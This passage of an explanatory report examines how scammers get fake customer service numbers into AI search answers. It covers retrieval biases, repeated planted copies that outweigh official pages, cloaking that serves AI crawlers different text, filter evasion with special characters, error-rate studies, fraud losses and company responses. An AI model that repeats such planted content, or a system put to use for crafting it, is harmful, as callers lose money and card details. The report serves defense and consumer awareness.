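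Norvane's contact page is at a disadvantage because it may never use the words "Norvane Air customer service phone number". Its heading is probably just "Contact us", since anyone who has reached the page already knows which company it belongs to.

### Which pages come back

The system runs its queries and ranks the results. Most of the products Chen and colleagues examined favored well-known domains, and ChatGPT's share of links to authoritative sites was nearly 50% higher than Google's. The team warns that this preference makes reputable sites more attractive targets for abuse, for instance through their comment sections.

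Norvane's own website may have a good reputation too, so the preference lets the university PDF compete but doesn't by itself put it ahead.

The best evidence that unread pages on respected platforms reach AI answers comes from advertising. For *GEOHunter* (2026), Tang, Wang and colleagues ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a Chinese GEO vendor. They used the accounts that published the articles to find others that worked the same way, and identified 3,755 accounts on three platforms. The median account on the video platform Bilibili had nine followers, but all nine AI systems questioned in October 2026 cited pages linked to the network. These pages made up between 4.5% and 20% of the cited pages the researchers could retrieve.

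That range is wide because it's hard to tell who is behind a page. The low figure covers only pages written by an account in the network, while the high figure also includes any page that names the network's client, even genuine press coverage. For ChatGPT, the low figure was 0% and the high figure 16%, so its answers may have contained little or none of the network's material. The low figure for Baidu's assistant Wenxin was 18%, largely because Wenxin drew on Baidu's own publishing platform. Tang and colleagues left out accounts that mostly advertised fake after-sales hotlines, which they judged to be a separate operation, so their results show how promotional pages get into AI answers but not how often planted numbers do.

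Norvane's numbers are also scattered. If the airline has 40 country pages with 40 different phone numbers, a question that doesn't mention a country matches none of them especially well, while the scammer has one number for everybody. If Norvane's website shows a number only after the visitor has used two menus, a search engine's stored copy of the page may not contain the number.

*AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes similar evidence from shopping questions. The company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about roughly 151 brands. Questions about a brand's regional websites seemed to produce risky answers more often than other questions, and smaller brands were the most likely to lose out to scam sites. The test covered online shops, not phone lines, but an airline with different contact details in every country presents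 the same difficulty.

If the official number never reaches the model, the model can give the planted one without rating a university PDF as more trustworthy than an airline, because the PDF is its only source. GEO demonstrations often benefit from the same lack of conflicting information. Tang and colleagues report that a Chinese consumer-rights broadcast in March 2026 showed a GEO service getting major assistants to recommend a fictitious product as the best in its category within days. Landymore mentions a BBC journalist who got ChatGPT to describe him as a champion hot dog eater, a claim that no published page denied.

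### Why spam defenses miss these pages

Chen and colleagues also found that nine AI search systems kept out 99.78% of the spam in their tests, which seems hard to reconcile with planted numbers for 374 brands. They collected 1,000 pairs of a query and a spam website that had got into Google's results, covering five well-known types of search spam. They then ran each query three times on each of the nine systems, for 27,000 requests in total. Most of the spam was stopped at the retrieval stage, which blocked 98.2% of the attacks that reached it.

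AI systems probably repeat planted numbers because the pages containing them differ from much of the spam in the tests. Many of the test pages had little to do with the query. Some were stuffed with unrelated trending words, and others mixed copied news text with advertising for illegal goods. An AI system can reject such pages because they don't answer the question or are plainly illicit. Chen and colleagues found that the systems favored harmless-looking text that matched the query. A page headed "Norvane Air customer service number" fits that description, with nothing wrong except the number.

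The experiment also used models that are now old, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5, and left out AI Overviews because they weren't reliably available. It counted only links to the spam site, so it would have missed a false phone number that appeared without one. Even if 99.78% of scammers' attempts also failed, 22 of every 10,000 would succeed, and scammers have published tens of thousands of planted pages.

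### Picking out the passage

The model usually sees only pieces of pages, so the scammer benefits from putting the company's name, the purpose of the call and the phone number close together. A sentence such as "To change a Norvane Air flight, call" followed by the number makes sense without the rest of the page. On Norvane's website, the same information may be spread over a table, with the country in one column, the department in another and the airline's name only in the logo. A piece of that table could contain the right number without showing what it's for.

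In the 450-site experiment, short paragraphs were the most effective technique on most systems. Chen and colleagues halved the average paragraph length on 50 of the sites. Those sites were about 11% of the total but 37.5% of the test sites that Perplexity cited in its final answers.

Aurascape thinks that scammers also benefit from writing in a question-and-answer format, which models can easily parse and quote. The experiment gives this little support. Of the six systems that cited any of the test sites in their answers, only one gave the question-and-answer sites more than their one-ninth share. It may be that a short, self-contained passage is what helps, and that the question above it adds little. (The test sites recommended products, though, and the format might matter more when the passenger's question is almost word for word the one on the page.)

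Once a model reads a passage, wording that matches the question does seem to make the passage more influential. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024) found that text influences models most when it closely follows the user's wording. For example, a model asked for "the best and cheapest smartphone" is likely to recommend a website that claims to sell the best and cheapest smartphones, whether or not it does.

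The same may be true of the word "official". In Aurascape's tests, an AI assistant called the scammers' number the official hotline when the question used that word, but called it a "commonly used" reservations line in response to the British Airways question. Aurascape's announcement doesn't show whether the assistant took "official" from the planted page or from the question. But *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that naming a source for a claim changes how much weight models give it, even when nothing in the text confirms that the claim came from that source. Scammers therefore have good reason to add "official" to their pages, which is easy to do.

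### Do authority and agreement persuade the model?

Sometimes the model receives both the company's real number and the planted one, and has to choose between them. Ariel Simon, one of the three Israeli researchers, attributes the wrong choice to a combination of authoritative websites and apparent public agreement. Experiments give some support to both parts of this explanation, although none of them involved phone numbers.

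*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave 13 language models conflicting information attributed to different types of sources. Overall, the models trusted governments most, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both governments and newspapers to individuals and social media users. This fits the scammers' preference for government websites, but it doesn't show that a model would trust a PDF on a government website over an airline's own page, because companies weren't among the four types tested. The government was also the stated source of the information in the experiment, whereas a city council whose website hosts a planted PDF about Norvane Air didn't write it.

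*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), the closest test of agreement, asked four models to judge claims from news reports. The models saw either one report or three copies of the same report. The table gives the share of claims each model accepted.

| What the model saw | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini Flash | Gemini Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
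| Three copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three different wordings | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

Llama 3.2 and phi4 were much more likely to accept a claim when copies of the same report appeared to come from different outlets, although copies should add almost nothing to the evidence. Gemini Flash accepted nearly every claim from a single report, so copies could make little difference. Gemini Pro was harder to fool with identical text but accepted every claim that came in three different wordings. A scammer who posts a number on several websites and varies the text around it, which takes little effort with a chatbot, would often fool all four models.

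The models also made poor use of information about where the copies came from. When a note disclosed that the three reports had a single source, Llama 3.2 still accepted 74% of the claims. Gemini Pro rejected all of them, even though it had accepted 64% when given one report with no note. It apparently treated the note as a warning, when it should have counted the three copies as one report.

Other research is less clear-cut. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) cites the GroupQA experiment, in which several paraphrases of one argument could outweigh distinct support. It also cites work in which duplicates and paraphrases did little to improve accuracy, while a varied set of documents helped a lot. *Evidence Integration* reports that most models were at least somewhat sensitive to whether sources depended on each other.

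The strongest evidence that AI answers don't simply favor whoever publishes the most pages comes from Tang and colleagues. They asked about 14 product categories in which the Chinese network was running long campaigns, and found no relationship between how many articles a client had published in the past year and how often AI answers named it. Fourteen clients are too few to rule out a modest effect, but a separate test with 40 clients also found no relationship. Appearing in the cited pages did matter. In another set of questions, answers named the client 59% of the time when at least one cited page named it, and 15% of the time when none did.

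This suggests that copies may help scammers in two ways. Publishing the number on six websites gives it six chances of getting into the retrieved text. Once several copies are there, the repetition may also make the model more likely to give that number. Simon's explanation is mainly about this second effect, and the experiments show that it's possible. But getting retrieved could account for much of the scammers' success, particularly when the company's own number is hard to find. The comparison between recommendations and phone numbers is also limited, because an answer can name five bicycle brands but will often give only one phone number.

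### Six planted pages against one official page

A hypothetical calculation shows how agreement among planted pages can outweigh good evidence. Suppose all six planted pages and Norvane's own page reach the model, and the false and real numbers seem equally likely at first.

If we assume that each planted page gives the right number 70% of the time and a wrong one 30% of the time, the odds in favor of its number are 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3 to 1. If the six pages are independent, their odds multiply to (0.7 / 0.3)^6, or about 161 to 1 in favor of the false number. Norvane's page, at an assumed 95% reliability, gives odds of only 0.95 / 0.05, or 19 to 1, in favor of the real number. The combined odds favor the false number by 161 / 19, or about 8.5 to 1, which leaves the real one with a probability of roughly 11%.

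Multiplying the evidence from the six pages is a mistake because one scammer wrote them all. The pages would count as six pieces of evidence only if their errors could have been independent, for instance if six travelers had each called the number and written down what happened. The scammer's text would be the same on every site whether the number was right or wrong, so the other five copies add no evidence after the first. Counted as a single source, the six pages favor the false number by just 2.3 to 1, and Norvane's page outweighs them by about 8 to 1. The real number's probability rises from 11% to 89%.

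The scammer would have needed only four pages. Counted as independent, they give odds of about 30 to 1 for the planted number, enough to outweigh the official page. To outweigh all six, Norvane's page would have to be more than 99.4% reliable.

This example illustrates an error in weighing evidence and doesn't describe how any product works. It also assumes 70% reliability, which is far too high for a page written to deceive callers. Other websites can help establish which bicycle is best, but an airline decides its own phone number, so their agreement should count for very little against a current number on Norvane's site. A system that weighed the evidence this way wouldn't need to count pages.

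Honest sites can also contribute to false agreement. If a travel blogger copies the number from the university PDF in good faith, the blog looks like independent confirmation but adds no more evidence than the scammer's own copies.

### Why a citation doesn't settle it

A citation is useful if it leads to the company's website and the number is there. Otherwise it may prove very little.

If the cited page is itself planted, software that checks whether citations support an answer would find nothing wrong. Tang and colleagues make this point about the Chinese network. In one of their examples, Wenxin repeated a promotional ranking of bicycle makers, with "one king and four queens". In one run it cited two pages for the ranking, but they shared a passage of 2,630 characters, so they were effectively one source. Google's AI Overviews handled the same claim much better, naming an established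 rival as the king and attributing the client's title to commercial promotion.

The number may also be missing from the cited page. An answer to the Norvane passenger could take the refund rules from the airline's website and the phone number from the PDF, then link only to the airline. This would arguably be worse than citing the PDF, because the airline's real web address would make the scammer's number look official. Chen and colleagues also found that more than 60% of the links from two open-source search tools, Khoj and Perplexica, were unreliable because the tools had made up web addresses.

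Even a passenger who opens the right page may not see the text the model received, because website owners can show different content to different visitors, a practice called cloaking. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Great AI Manipulation* (2025) summarizes an experiment in which the security company SPLX created a website for a fictional designer named Zerphina Quortane. People who visited saw an ordinary portfolio, but AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI systems, received a version that called her a "Notorious Product Saboteur", and the AI systems repeated that description.

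A scammer with full control of a website could hide a phone number in the same way. BengalSEO does something similar when it shows unwanted visitors a harmless page. Cloaking would be harder on a review site or in an uploaded PDF, because the scammer doesn't control what the server sends to each visitor. The planted pages that ZeroFox and Woodard found showed their numbers openly.

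## How often do AI systems give wrong contact details, and what does it cost callers?

In the best-known measurement, a marketing agency reported that AI systems get companies' phone numbers wrong 36% of the time. The agency didn't check how many of those numbers were scams, and some of them probably work. The Dark Sourcery study counted 374 attacked brands but doesn't give a failure rate. No published test seems to measure how often asking an AI system for a phone number leads to a scammer.

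### Numbers missing from the service page

The 36% figure is from Seer Interactive's *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*. Seer asked seven AI systems (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity, Meta's assistant, and Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews) 178 questions, such as "What is Chase Bank's phone number?" The systems gave a number 91% of the time. The article is undated, but AI Mode first appeared in 2025, so the test was run that year or later.

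Seer checked the numbers in three ways. Only 27% matched the company's Google Business Profile, the entry a business maintains for Google's search and maps. Seer found 64% on one of the company's own customer service pages, and the remaining 36% is the figure in the headline. When an answer cited a page, the number was on that page 93% of the time.

A number can fail the service page check and still be genuine. Seer gives the example of the hotel group IHG. An AI Overview gave one number, and an AI model gave another that came from the complaints site Pissed Consumer. IHG's website lists several numbers by country. Seer acknowledges that all of them may reach IHG.

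The 93% figure suggests that the AI systems seldom invented numbers. If the two checks covered roughly the same answers, numbers missing from their cited pages could account for at most 7 of the 36 percentage points. The AI systems would have copied the rest, at least 29 points, correctly from some web page. Such a number could be an old directory entry, a line for a different department or a planted number. Seer didn't sort them, so its test doesn't show how many were fraudulent.

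A planted number could get into AI answers through third-party sites, which made up 59% of the cited sources. The most common was GetHuman, a site that lists companies' customer service numbers.

Seer also reports that Gemini was the most accurate system, at 89%, and ChatGPT the least, at 68%. These figures must come from a different check or a different set of answers than the overall result of 64%, which otherwise couldn't be lower than the worst system's score. They are therefore poor evidence about which system is safer for finding a customer service number.

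Seer's founder, Wil Reynolds, asked six AI models for his own agency's phone number. Four gave a number, but only one was correct. The sample is tiny, but Reynolds knows his own number, so this test doesn't have the IHG problem. Scammers have little reason to impersonate a marketing agency, so the three wrong numbers were more likely invented, outdated or misfiled than planted.

These errors can also harm people who never asked a chatbot anything. Freiberger's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out Your Real Phone Number* describes a Reddit user who kept getting calls from strangers looking for a locksmith, a lawyer or a car repair shop. The news site SOFX mentions a software developer in Israel whose number Gemini reportedly included in customer service instructions. As with the Spanish engineer, these callers reached a confused stranger instead of a fake call center.

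### Login addresses

*Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, by the security company Netcraft, covers web addresses instead of phone numbers. Netcraft asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands, wording the questions as a customer who had lost a bookmark might. Over several rounds, the models gave 97 different domains. Of these, 64 belonged to the right brand, 28 were unregistered or inactive, and 5 belonged to unrelated but legitimate businesses. Netcraft didn't class any of them as phishing sites.

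The inactive domains are still a risk, because a scammer can register one that a model tends to suggest and build a false login page there. But Netcraft counted each domain once, however many answers included it, so its figures don't support its warning that more than one in three users could end up on a site the brand doesn't own. Suppose the models had answered 1,000 questions, with 960 answers giving one of the same 64 correct domains and the other 40 giving 33 different wrong ones. About a third of the domains would be wrong, but only 4% of the answers would be.

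GPT-4.1 is also an old model, and Netcraft describes its errors as hallucinations, so the test mostly measures how often the model makes up answers. One Perplexity case is closer to the planted-number scam. When asked for the Wells Fargo login page, Perplexity's top link was to an imitation of the bank's site hosted on Google Sites, a free service, and the real site appeared further down.

Both companies have a commercial interest in the problem. Seer sells GEO services to brands that want AI systems to describe them correctly, and Netcraft sells services that detect and remove fraudulent pages. Their raw counts are useful, but both headlines make the danger look larger than the counts do.

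### Tests with a planted page

Academic researchers have less commercial interest in the results, but they have mostly measured things other than wrong contact details. *Unsafe LLM-Based Search* (2025) didn't test phone numbers, but it found that many answers from seven AI search products could include risky or malicious content, even when the question was harmless.

The most relevant recent experiment is *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026). A data void is a search topic on which little reliable information exists. The researchers prepared 56 data voids, published one page of their own about each, and then questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The planted page appeared in 31% of the answers, which usually included both its content and a link to it. The models gave a warning with only 26.8% of the planted content they used or cited.

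The team tested three levels of website visibility, from an old domain that search engines index automatically to a new one that search engines had to discover. At the two higher levels, the planted page turned up in 42.3% of answers. If each level made up a third of the test, the success rate on the least visible sites was about 8%. This helps explain why scammers make the effort to get onto university websites and YouTube.

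Users couldn't do much to protect themselves. Skeptical wording lowered the success rate slightly. Guerra and colleagues found no evidence that the choice of model made a large difference, though their sample was too small to rule out a modest one.

The 31% figure is probably too high for a large airline, whose genuine numbers appear on many websites. It may be more accurate for a company that has no customer phone line, since there is no genuine number to find instead of the planted one. Scammers also publish far more than one page per company, which should improve their chances.

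### Do people notice fake numbers?

Virgin Media O2, a British telecoms company, released a public survey on fake customer service numbers in April 2026. According to the IET, a British engineering institution, 13% of respondents said a search engine or AI tool had shown them one, and 22% were unsure whether numbers they had found online were genuine. National Technology News' *Virgin Media O2 warns of surge in AI-powered scam phone numbers* puts the share at 27% among people aged 25 to 34.

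These answers are hard to convert into a rate. The question combined search engines with AI tools, so the answers don't show how much AI adds to the older problem of fake numbers in search results. Respondents could report only the fakes they had recognized, so someone who paid an inflated fee without finding out would have answered no. Some people may also have answered yes because they distrusted a genuine number. The higher share among younger adults could mean that they see more fakes or are better at spotting them.

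The survey is more useful on whether people check numbers, because its questions on this were specifically about phone numbers. About one in ten people said they always trust a phone number generated by AI, and 15% said they never take extra steps to verify one. Both figures are far below the 92% in the Israeli press reports.

### What the scammer asks for

A caller's loss depends largely on what the scammer wants, and some scammers only overcharge. Tech Edition's *Google's AI results show fake support numbers, raising scam concerns* describes a false Southwest Airlines number that appeared in an AI Overview. The people behind it allegedly tried to charge customers hundreds of dollars for simple changes, such as correcting a misspelled name on a ticket. People probably report this type of loss least, since they may never notice they were overcharged.

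Other call centers steal card details. The Washington Post's *Google's AI pointed him to a customer service number* (2025) gives the fullest account of such a call. Alex Rivlin, who runs a real estate company in Las Vegas, needed a shuttle to a Royal Caribbean cruise ship in Venice. When he couldn't find a phone number in the company's app, he searched Google for "royal caribbean customer service phone number 24 hours usa", according to Slashdot's *Google's AI Overviews Led Users Astray*, and called the number highlighted in the AI Overview.

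The man who answered knew the shuttles' prices and pickup points, and he persuasively explained some fees and gratuities that Rivlin questioned. He offered to waive the shuttle fee, and Rivlin agreed to pay $768 and gave his card details. Rivlin noticed that the charge was under an unfamiliar company name. The next day, two more charges appeared that he hadn't agreed to. He canceled the card and got the charges reversed, though The Washington Post doesn't specify whether that included the $768.

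Rivlin lost little in the end, but he had to watch for further charges and attempts at identity theft. The Post's columnist and Mike Blumenthal, a search analyst, found that Google and ChatGPT also gave the same false number for Disney and Princess cruises.

Marcia Hannon, the traveler with the Swiss flight, was luckier still because American Express didn't approve the $4,500 charge. Both cases show the advantage of paying by credit card, because someone other than the victim can stop or reverse the payment. Scammers can also steal payment details without a phone call. Landymore reports in *ChatGPT Caught Recommending “Products” That Are Just Scams* that ChatGPT sent shoppers to clones of defunct shopping sites that took their money and bank details.

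A false bank number can lead to a stolen login, which may expose everything in the account even if the caller makes no payment. Seer Interactive ran its test after a Reddit user showed ChatGPT giving out a scam number for Chase. Seer doesn't report that anyone called the number, so there is no known loss. But a customer who believes they are talking to Chase has reason to answer security questions or read out a one-time code, which could give the scammer access to the account.

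Scammers can also persuade the caller to send the money. Several such cases involve Swiggy, an Indian food delivery company that handles complaints in its app and has no official customer care line. In a case that Slashdot took from Reddit, a person searched for "Swiggy customer care number" and got a false one from an AI Overview. The scammers asked for money and tried to get the person to share their screen. Screen sharing lets scammers watch the victim open a banking app, and they may see passwords or codes.

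Tech Edition reports that a 65-year-old man lost more than $3,000 after searching Google for "Swiggy call centre". The article doesn't specify how the scammers took the money, whether he got any of it back, or whether the number came from an AI answer or an ordinary search result. Among the cases with a known sum, his is the largest loss with no reported refund, but it may not have involved AI. The case most clearly tied to an AI answer ended with a refund.

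Tech Edition also asked Google's AI Mode for Swiggy's number. The answer was correct that Swiggy mainly resolves problems in its app, but it listed three phone numbers as contact options. One was a genuine Swiggy number for signing up business partners. The other two were in no official directory. One of those had come up in a customer's complaint on a consumer website and was probably fraudulent, while the other could have been a scam or a genuine number listed for the wrong purpose. Finding out how many wrong numbers are scams would require checking hundreds of answers this way.

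### The official loss figures

US agencies collect far more cases, but they sort them by type of fraud. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), from the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, has a category for tech and customer support fraud, which covers anyone who poses as support staff. It was the third most costly type of crime in the report, after investment fraud and business email scams. People over 60 reported nearly half the losses.

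The table compares it with related figures for 2025. Each average is the total loss divided by the number of complaints, including those with no loss. The rows overlap, so they don't add up to a total.

| Type of complaint | Complaints | Reported losses | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tech and customer support fraud | 47,794 | $2.13 billion | $44,700 |
| The part of it that mentions AI | 574 | $19.5 million | $33,900 |
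| Credit card and check fraud | 18,774 | $283 million | $15,100 |
| Account takeover | About 4,700 | $360 million | $76,500 |
| Gold couriers | About 725 | $312 million | $430,000 |

In the courier cases, scammers pose as support staff or government officials and persuade people to hand cash or precious metals to a courier. A few hundred such cases can cost more than a great many stolen card numbers. The average loss in a support fraud complaint is about 58 times Rivlin's $768. The $2.13 billion is therefore a poor guide to the cost of a typical call to a false airline number, which may be hundreds of dollars or nothing.

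The US Federal Trade Commission counts a wider range of impersonation scams. The FTC (2026) received more than 1 million reports of imposter scams in 2025, with losses of $3.5 billion, up nearly 20% on the year before. A June 2026 FTC release attributed nearly $1 billion of this to scammers who impersonated businesses, compared with $866 million in 2024. Bank impersonators took the most. The FTC and FBI totals can't simply be added together, because some victims report to both and the FTC's database also includes reports from other government agencies.

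Actual losses are certainly higher. Greisman, an FTC official quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*, says reported losses are a fraction of the real total because many victims never report. People most often named credit cards as their payment method, but they lost the most money through bank payments, followed by cryptocurrency. This fits the individual cases, in which card companies stopped or reversed charges.

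### Why the official figures can't isolate AI answers

The FBI applies its AI label to any complaint that mentions AI, so its 574 complaints are not a count of people whom an AI answer sent to a fake call center. The FBI's examples concern scammers who use AI themselves, for instance to clone a voice, write messages or create a fake profile. A victim who heard a cloned voice from a fake bank representative could be among the 574 without having seen an AI answer.

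Many victims of AI answers would also be missing from that figure. Someone who dialed a number at the top of Google's results page may describe it as "a number I found on Google" without mentioning AI. The FBI notes, in discussing investment fraud, that many victims don't realize how much AI was involved. Each complaint also gets only one crime type, so the bureau could file a case like Rivlin's under credit card fraud instead of customer support fraud.

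The FTC records how a scam reached the victim. Its June release mentions texts, phone calls, emails, social media and search engine results, but not AI answers. A false number in an AI Overview might count as a search result, but it's unclear how the FTC would classify one from ChatGPT.

Changes over time don't help much either in judging the effect of AI answers. Among people over 60, complaints about support fraud fell slightly in 2024, the year Google launched AI Overviews in the United States, but reported losses rose by two-thirds. In 2025, complaints rose by 27% and losses by only 6%. AI answers may have contributed to these increases, but so may a few large courier or cryptocurrency cases, or greater willingness to report.

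### How large could the problem be?

Estimating the number of victims would require knowing how many people ask AI systems for phone numbers, how often the answer contains a planted number, how many people call it, and how many callers lose money. None of these figures is public.

Suppose, for illustration, that AI systems answer a million questions about customer service numbers a day and give a planted number in one answer out of 1,000. If one person in ten then calls the number and one caller in five loses money, there are 20 victims a day, or 7,300 a year. The published tests are also compatible with a planted number in one answer out of 10,000, which would mean 730 victims a year, or in one out of 100, which would mean 73,000.

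The total cost is even less certain. If 7,300 victims each lost $768, the amount Rivlin nearly lost, they would lose about $5.6 million a year. If each lost the average loss in the FBI's support fraud complaints, the total would be about $326 million.

The evidence shows that AI answers from several companies have contained scammers' numbers, and that at least one caller paid as a result. Most wrong contact details probably aren't fraudulent, since many of the examples are outdated listings, other departments' numbers and inactive web addresses. The evidence doesn't show whether AI answers have increased the total amount of this fraud. Some of the people who now call a number from an AI Overview would have found the same number in ordinary search results a few years ago.

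## How did Google, OpenAI and the impersonated companies respond?

Google ruled the researchers' report outside the scope of its vulnerability reward program, and OpenAI closed the report as not reproducible. Most of the impersonated companies the researchers contacted replied that because nobody had broken into their systems, they had neither the ability nor the responsibility to fix the problem.

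These accounts seem to come from the researchers' side. Globes quotes only the phrases "out of scope" and "not reproducible" from the two replies, and includes no statement that Google or OpenAI made to the newspaper. NEWSru.co.il gives nearly the same account but credits it to another Israeli outlet, Israel Defense, so it may not be independent. It says OpenAI closed the report because the results couldn't be reproduced consistently, which leaves open whether OpenAI's staff ever saw a false number.

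Neither Google nor OpenAI took a legal position in its reported reply, although Globes described the replies in its headline as denying liability. Google decided that one of its programs doesn't handle such reports, and OpenAI decided that it couldn't confirm this one. Whether either company accepts a security report doesn't determine whether it owes anything to a caller who lost money. The impersonated companies, which the headline doesn't mention, came closest to denying responsibility in their replies.

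### What a vulnerability reward program is for

A company uses a vulnerability reward program, or bug bounty, to receive and judge outsiders' reports of security flaws and pay for the valid ones. For example, a researcher might discover that changing one digit in a web address opens a stranger's email account. She sends the company the steps, and an engineer repeats them. If the account opens, the company fixes the code and pays her. The company learns of the flaw before criminals use it, and the researcher has a good reason not to sell it to them.

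According to Globes, Google classified reports of misleading AI-generated information as out of scope. Reporting programs need such limits because anyone can submit a report and each one takes staff time. The exclusion applies whether or not a report is accurate, so Google was not disputing the researchers' findings when it refused their report.

There is a reasonable case for the exclusion. The email flaw comes from faulty code, so an engineer can fix it by correcting the code. A planted number usually doesn't come from a coding fault, and removing the page it came from doesn't stop the scammer from publishing another. Paying for reports of planted numbers could also encourage more of them, because someone could plant a number, wait for an AI answer to repeat it and then claim the reward.

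Lasker says consumers will remain "completely unprotected" until technology companies treat AI disinformation as a security vulnerability. "Completely" is too strong, since Google fights spam in its search results whether or not it pays people for reporting it. But he has a point about treating this as a security problem. The category "misleading information" covers both a model that gets a museum's opening hours wrong and a scammer who gets a fake phone number for a bank into the model's answers. The second case has an attacker, a repeatable method and victims, which is the kind of problem security teams exist to handle.

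Besides a list of bad answers, the researchers' findings included the emojis and special characters that get phone numbers past filters. A filter that misses a disguised digit is much more like the email flaw, because an engineer can fix it once and block many numbers.

Google could exclude planted numbers from its reward program and still act on the report if the staff who received it passed it to the people who deal with search spam. Globes doesn't report whether they did. A traveler who finds one false number can use Google's form for reporting spam in search results, or give feedback on an answer in AI Overviews or ChatGPT. These channels are a poor fit for a team with tens of thousands of malicious pages and a description of how the scammers work.

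Reporting a false result may sometimes help. Android Authority mentions a Reddit user who got one when trying to contact British Airways, reported it, and noted three months later that it had been fixed. It's unclear whether the report led to the fix.

### What the two companies had said before

Google had been answering questions about false phone numbers for at least two years. When the columnist Ovide (2024) asked about bogus business listings in Google search, a spokesperson said the company acts quickly once it identifies listings as spam or misrepresentation. Ovide noted that Google didn't explain why the scams kept coming back or say how often they tricked people. In one of her examples, a man called a number that a Google listing presented as support for Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, and the impostor who answered reportedly stole $100,000.

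In August 2025, after Alex Rivlin called the fake cruise line number, Google told The Washington Post that AI Overviews and search results effectively directed people to official customer service information for common types of searches. It said it had "taken action" on several of the newspaper's examples and was working on improvements for "rarer queries like these". TechSpot's *New scam uses Google AI search results to trick travelers* reported that the examples had been removed, though "taken action" does not necessarily mean removal.

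"Rarer queries" may be accurate, but it is a weak defense. Customers can ask for a phone number in thousands of slightly different ways, so these queries can be common as a group even if few people type any one of them, such as Rivlin's request for a Royal Caribbean number "24 hours usa". Scammers can also target the unusual wordings, since the official page is less likely to match them.

In 2025, OpenAI told the Post that many of the pages ChatGPT had referenced with the false cruise number appeared to have been removed, and that its information can take time to update "after abusive content is removed at the source". This is a fair description of how retrieval works. If the number came from a web search, deleting every copy of the page should eventually get rid of it. OpenAI's statement is therefore more accurate for this scam than the comment David Brumley of the security company Bugcrowd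 made to Security Boulevard that AI "can't unlearn bad data", which is a problem for something a model learned in training. But OpenAI's approach depends on website owners noticing the pages.

Google later made the broader claim to WIRED that its anti-spam protections are "highly effective" at keeping scams out of AI Overviews and at showing official support numbers "where possible", according to a statement quoted on the link blog skybrian. The quoted statement includes no failure rate, and at Google's scale even a very low one would leave many people with a fake support number.

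Google also recommends extra searches to confirm a phone number, according to The National CIO Review's *AI Search Summaries Are Being Manipulated by Scammers*. This is good advice if the second search takes the caller to the company's own website, but another copy of the scammer's text will falsely reassure them.

Google gave a similar reply in Consumer NZ's *Google's AI told me a scam email was legit*, about an AI Overview that described a scam email as legitimate. It said that the vast majority of AI Overviews were helpful and factual, that people could easily visit the links, and that it used mistakes to improve its systems. Its examples of mistakes were cases where its features "misinterpret web content or miss some context". Neither example describes a planted phone number well, because the AI system has usually copied the page correctly.

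The Post's few examples apparently got more of a response than the Israeli researchers' report on 374 brands. One likely reason is that the Post asked the companies about particular phone numbers, which someone could look up and act on. The researchers filed a security report, and the staff who first review those have to decide whether it describes a security flaw they can confirm.

### Does it matter that the answers vary?

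OpenAI objected that language models' responses differ from one query to the next. The researchers agree that they do and, according to NEWSru.co.il, called most of their own results statistical. But they dispute that this is a reason to close the report.

If a false number appears in 2% of the answers to a certain question, an employee who asks ten times has only an 18% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.98^10), and one who asks a hundred times has an 87% chance. But if customers ask the question a million times, about 20,000 answers will contain the scammer's number. The table shows the same calculation for other rates.

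| Share of answers with the false number | Chance of seeing it in 10 tries | Chance of seeing it in 100 tries | False answers per million questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | 100,000 |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | 20,000 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 1,000 |

These rates are invented, since neither the researchers' failure rates nor OpenAI's number of tries is public. But they show that a few clean answers are very weak evidence that a problem is gone or was never there. If the false phone number appears in 2% of answers, it takes 149 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At 0.1%, it takes nearly 3,000 tries, which is too many to do by hand.

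The same arithmetic applies when a company claims to have fixed a problem. If the false British Airways result had appeared in only 2% of searches, a single clean search three months later would be almost no evidence of a fix, because 98% of searches would have been clean before it.

The calculation also assumes that each try is independent, which may not be true. The answer could depend on the user's location, the exact wording, earlier messages in the conversation or the version of the model. For example, a false phone number might appear in half the answers in Chicago and none in San Francisco. An employee in San Francisco could then ask a thousand times without seeing it, unless they reproduced the original conditions.

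OpenAI has a better argument than the variability of chatbot answers alone. When its staff can't reproduce a false number, they can't tell whether the chatbot rarely gives it, stopped giving it because someone deleted the page, or never gave it. A screenshot doesn't settle this, because anyone can edit one, or tell the chatbot earlier in the conversation to give a particular number. A program that pays for reports of flaws has to guard against such fakes. OpenAI also can't check that a fix worked without knowing what the flaw looks like.

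That justifies asking for better evidence, but requiring the same result every time would exclude a large share of the mistakes that language models make. Software engineers already deal with intermittent faults, such as a program that crashes only when two tasks finish in the wrong order. They look through the program's records and measure how often the crash occurs.

### What would confirm a report

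Globes writes that the researchers gave OpenAI "concrete, documented evidence of active scams" but doesn't describe the evidence. Their system examined the false detail in an answer together with its source. Both would help a company confirm the case, but it would need a few more things to do so reliably.

The most useful evidence is a link to the conversation, or the account and exact time, because OpenAI could use it to look up what ChatGPT said, if it still has the record. If it also keeps the search queries and retrieved passages, it could see where the phone number came from. OpenAI wouldn't have to reproduce the answer, and a forged screenshot would have no matching record.

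The report should also give the test conditions, including the exact question, the product and model, the language, the location and whether the chatbot searched the web. A dated copy of the planted page lets the company check the source even after the website owner deletes it.

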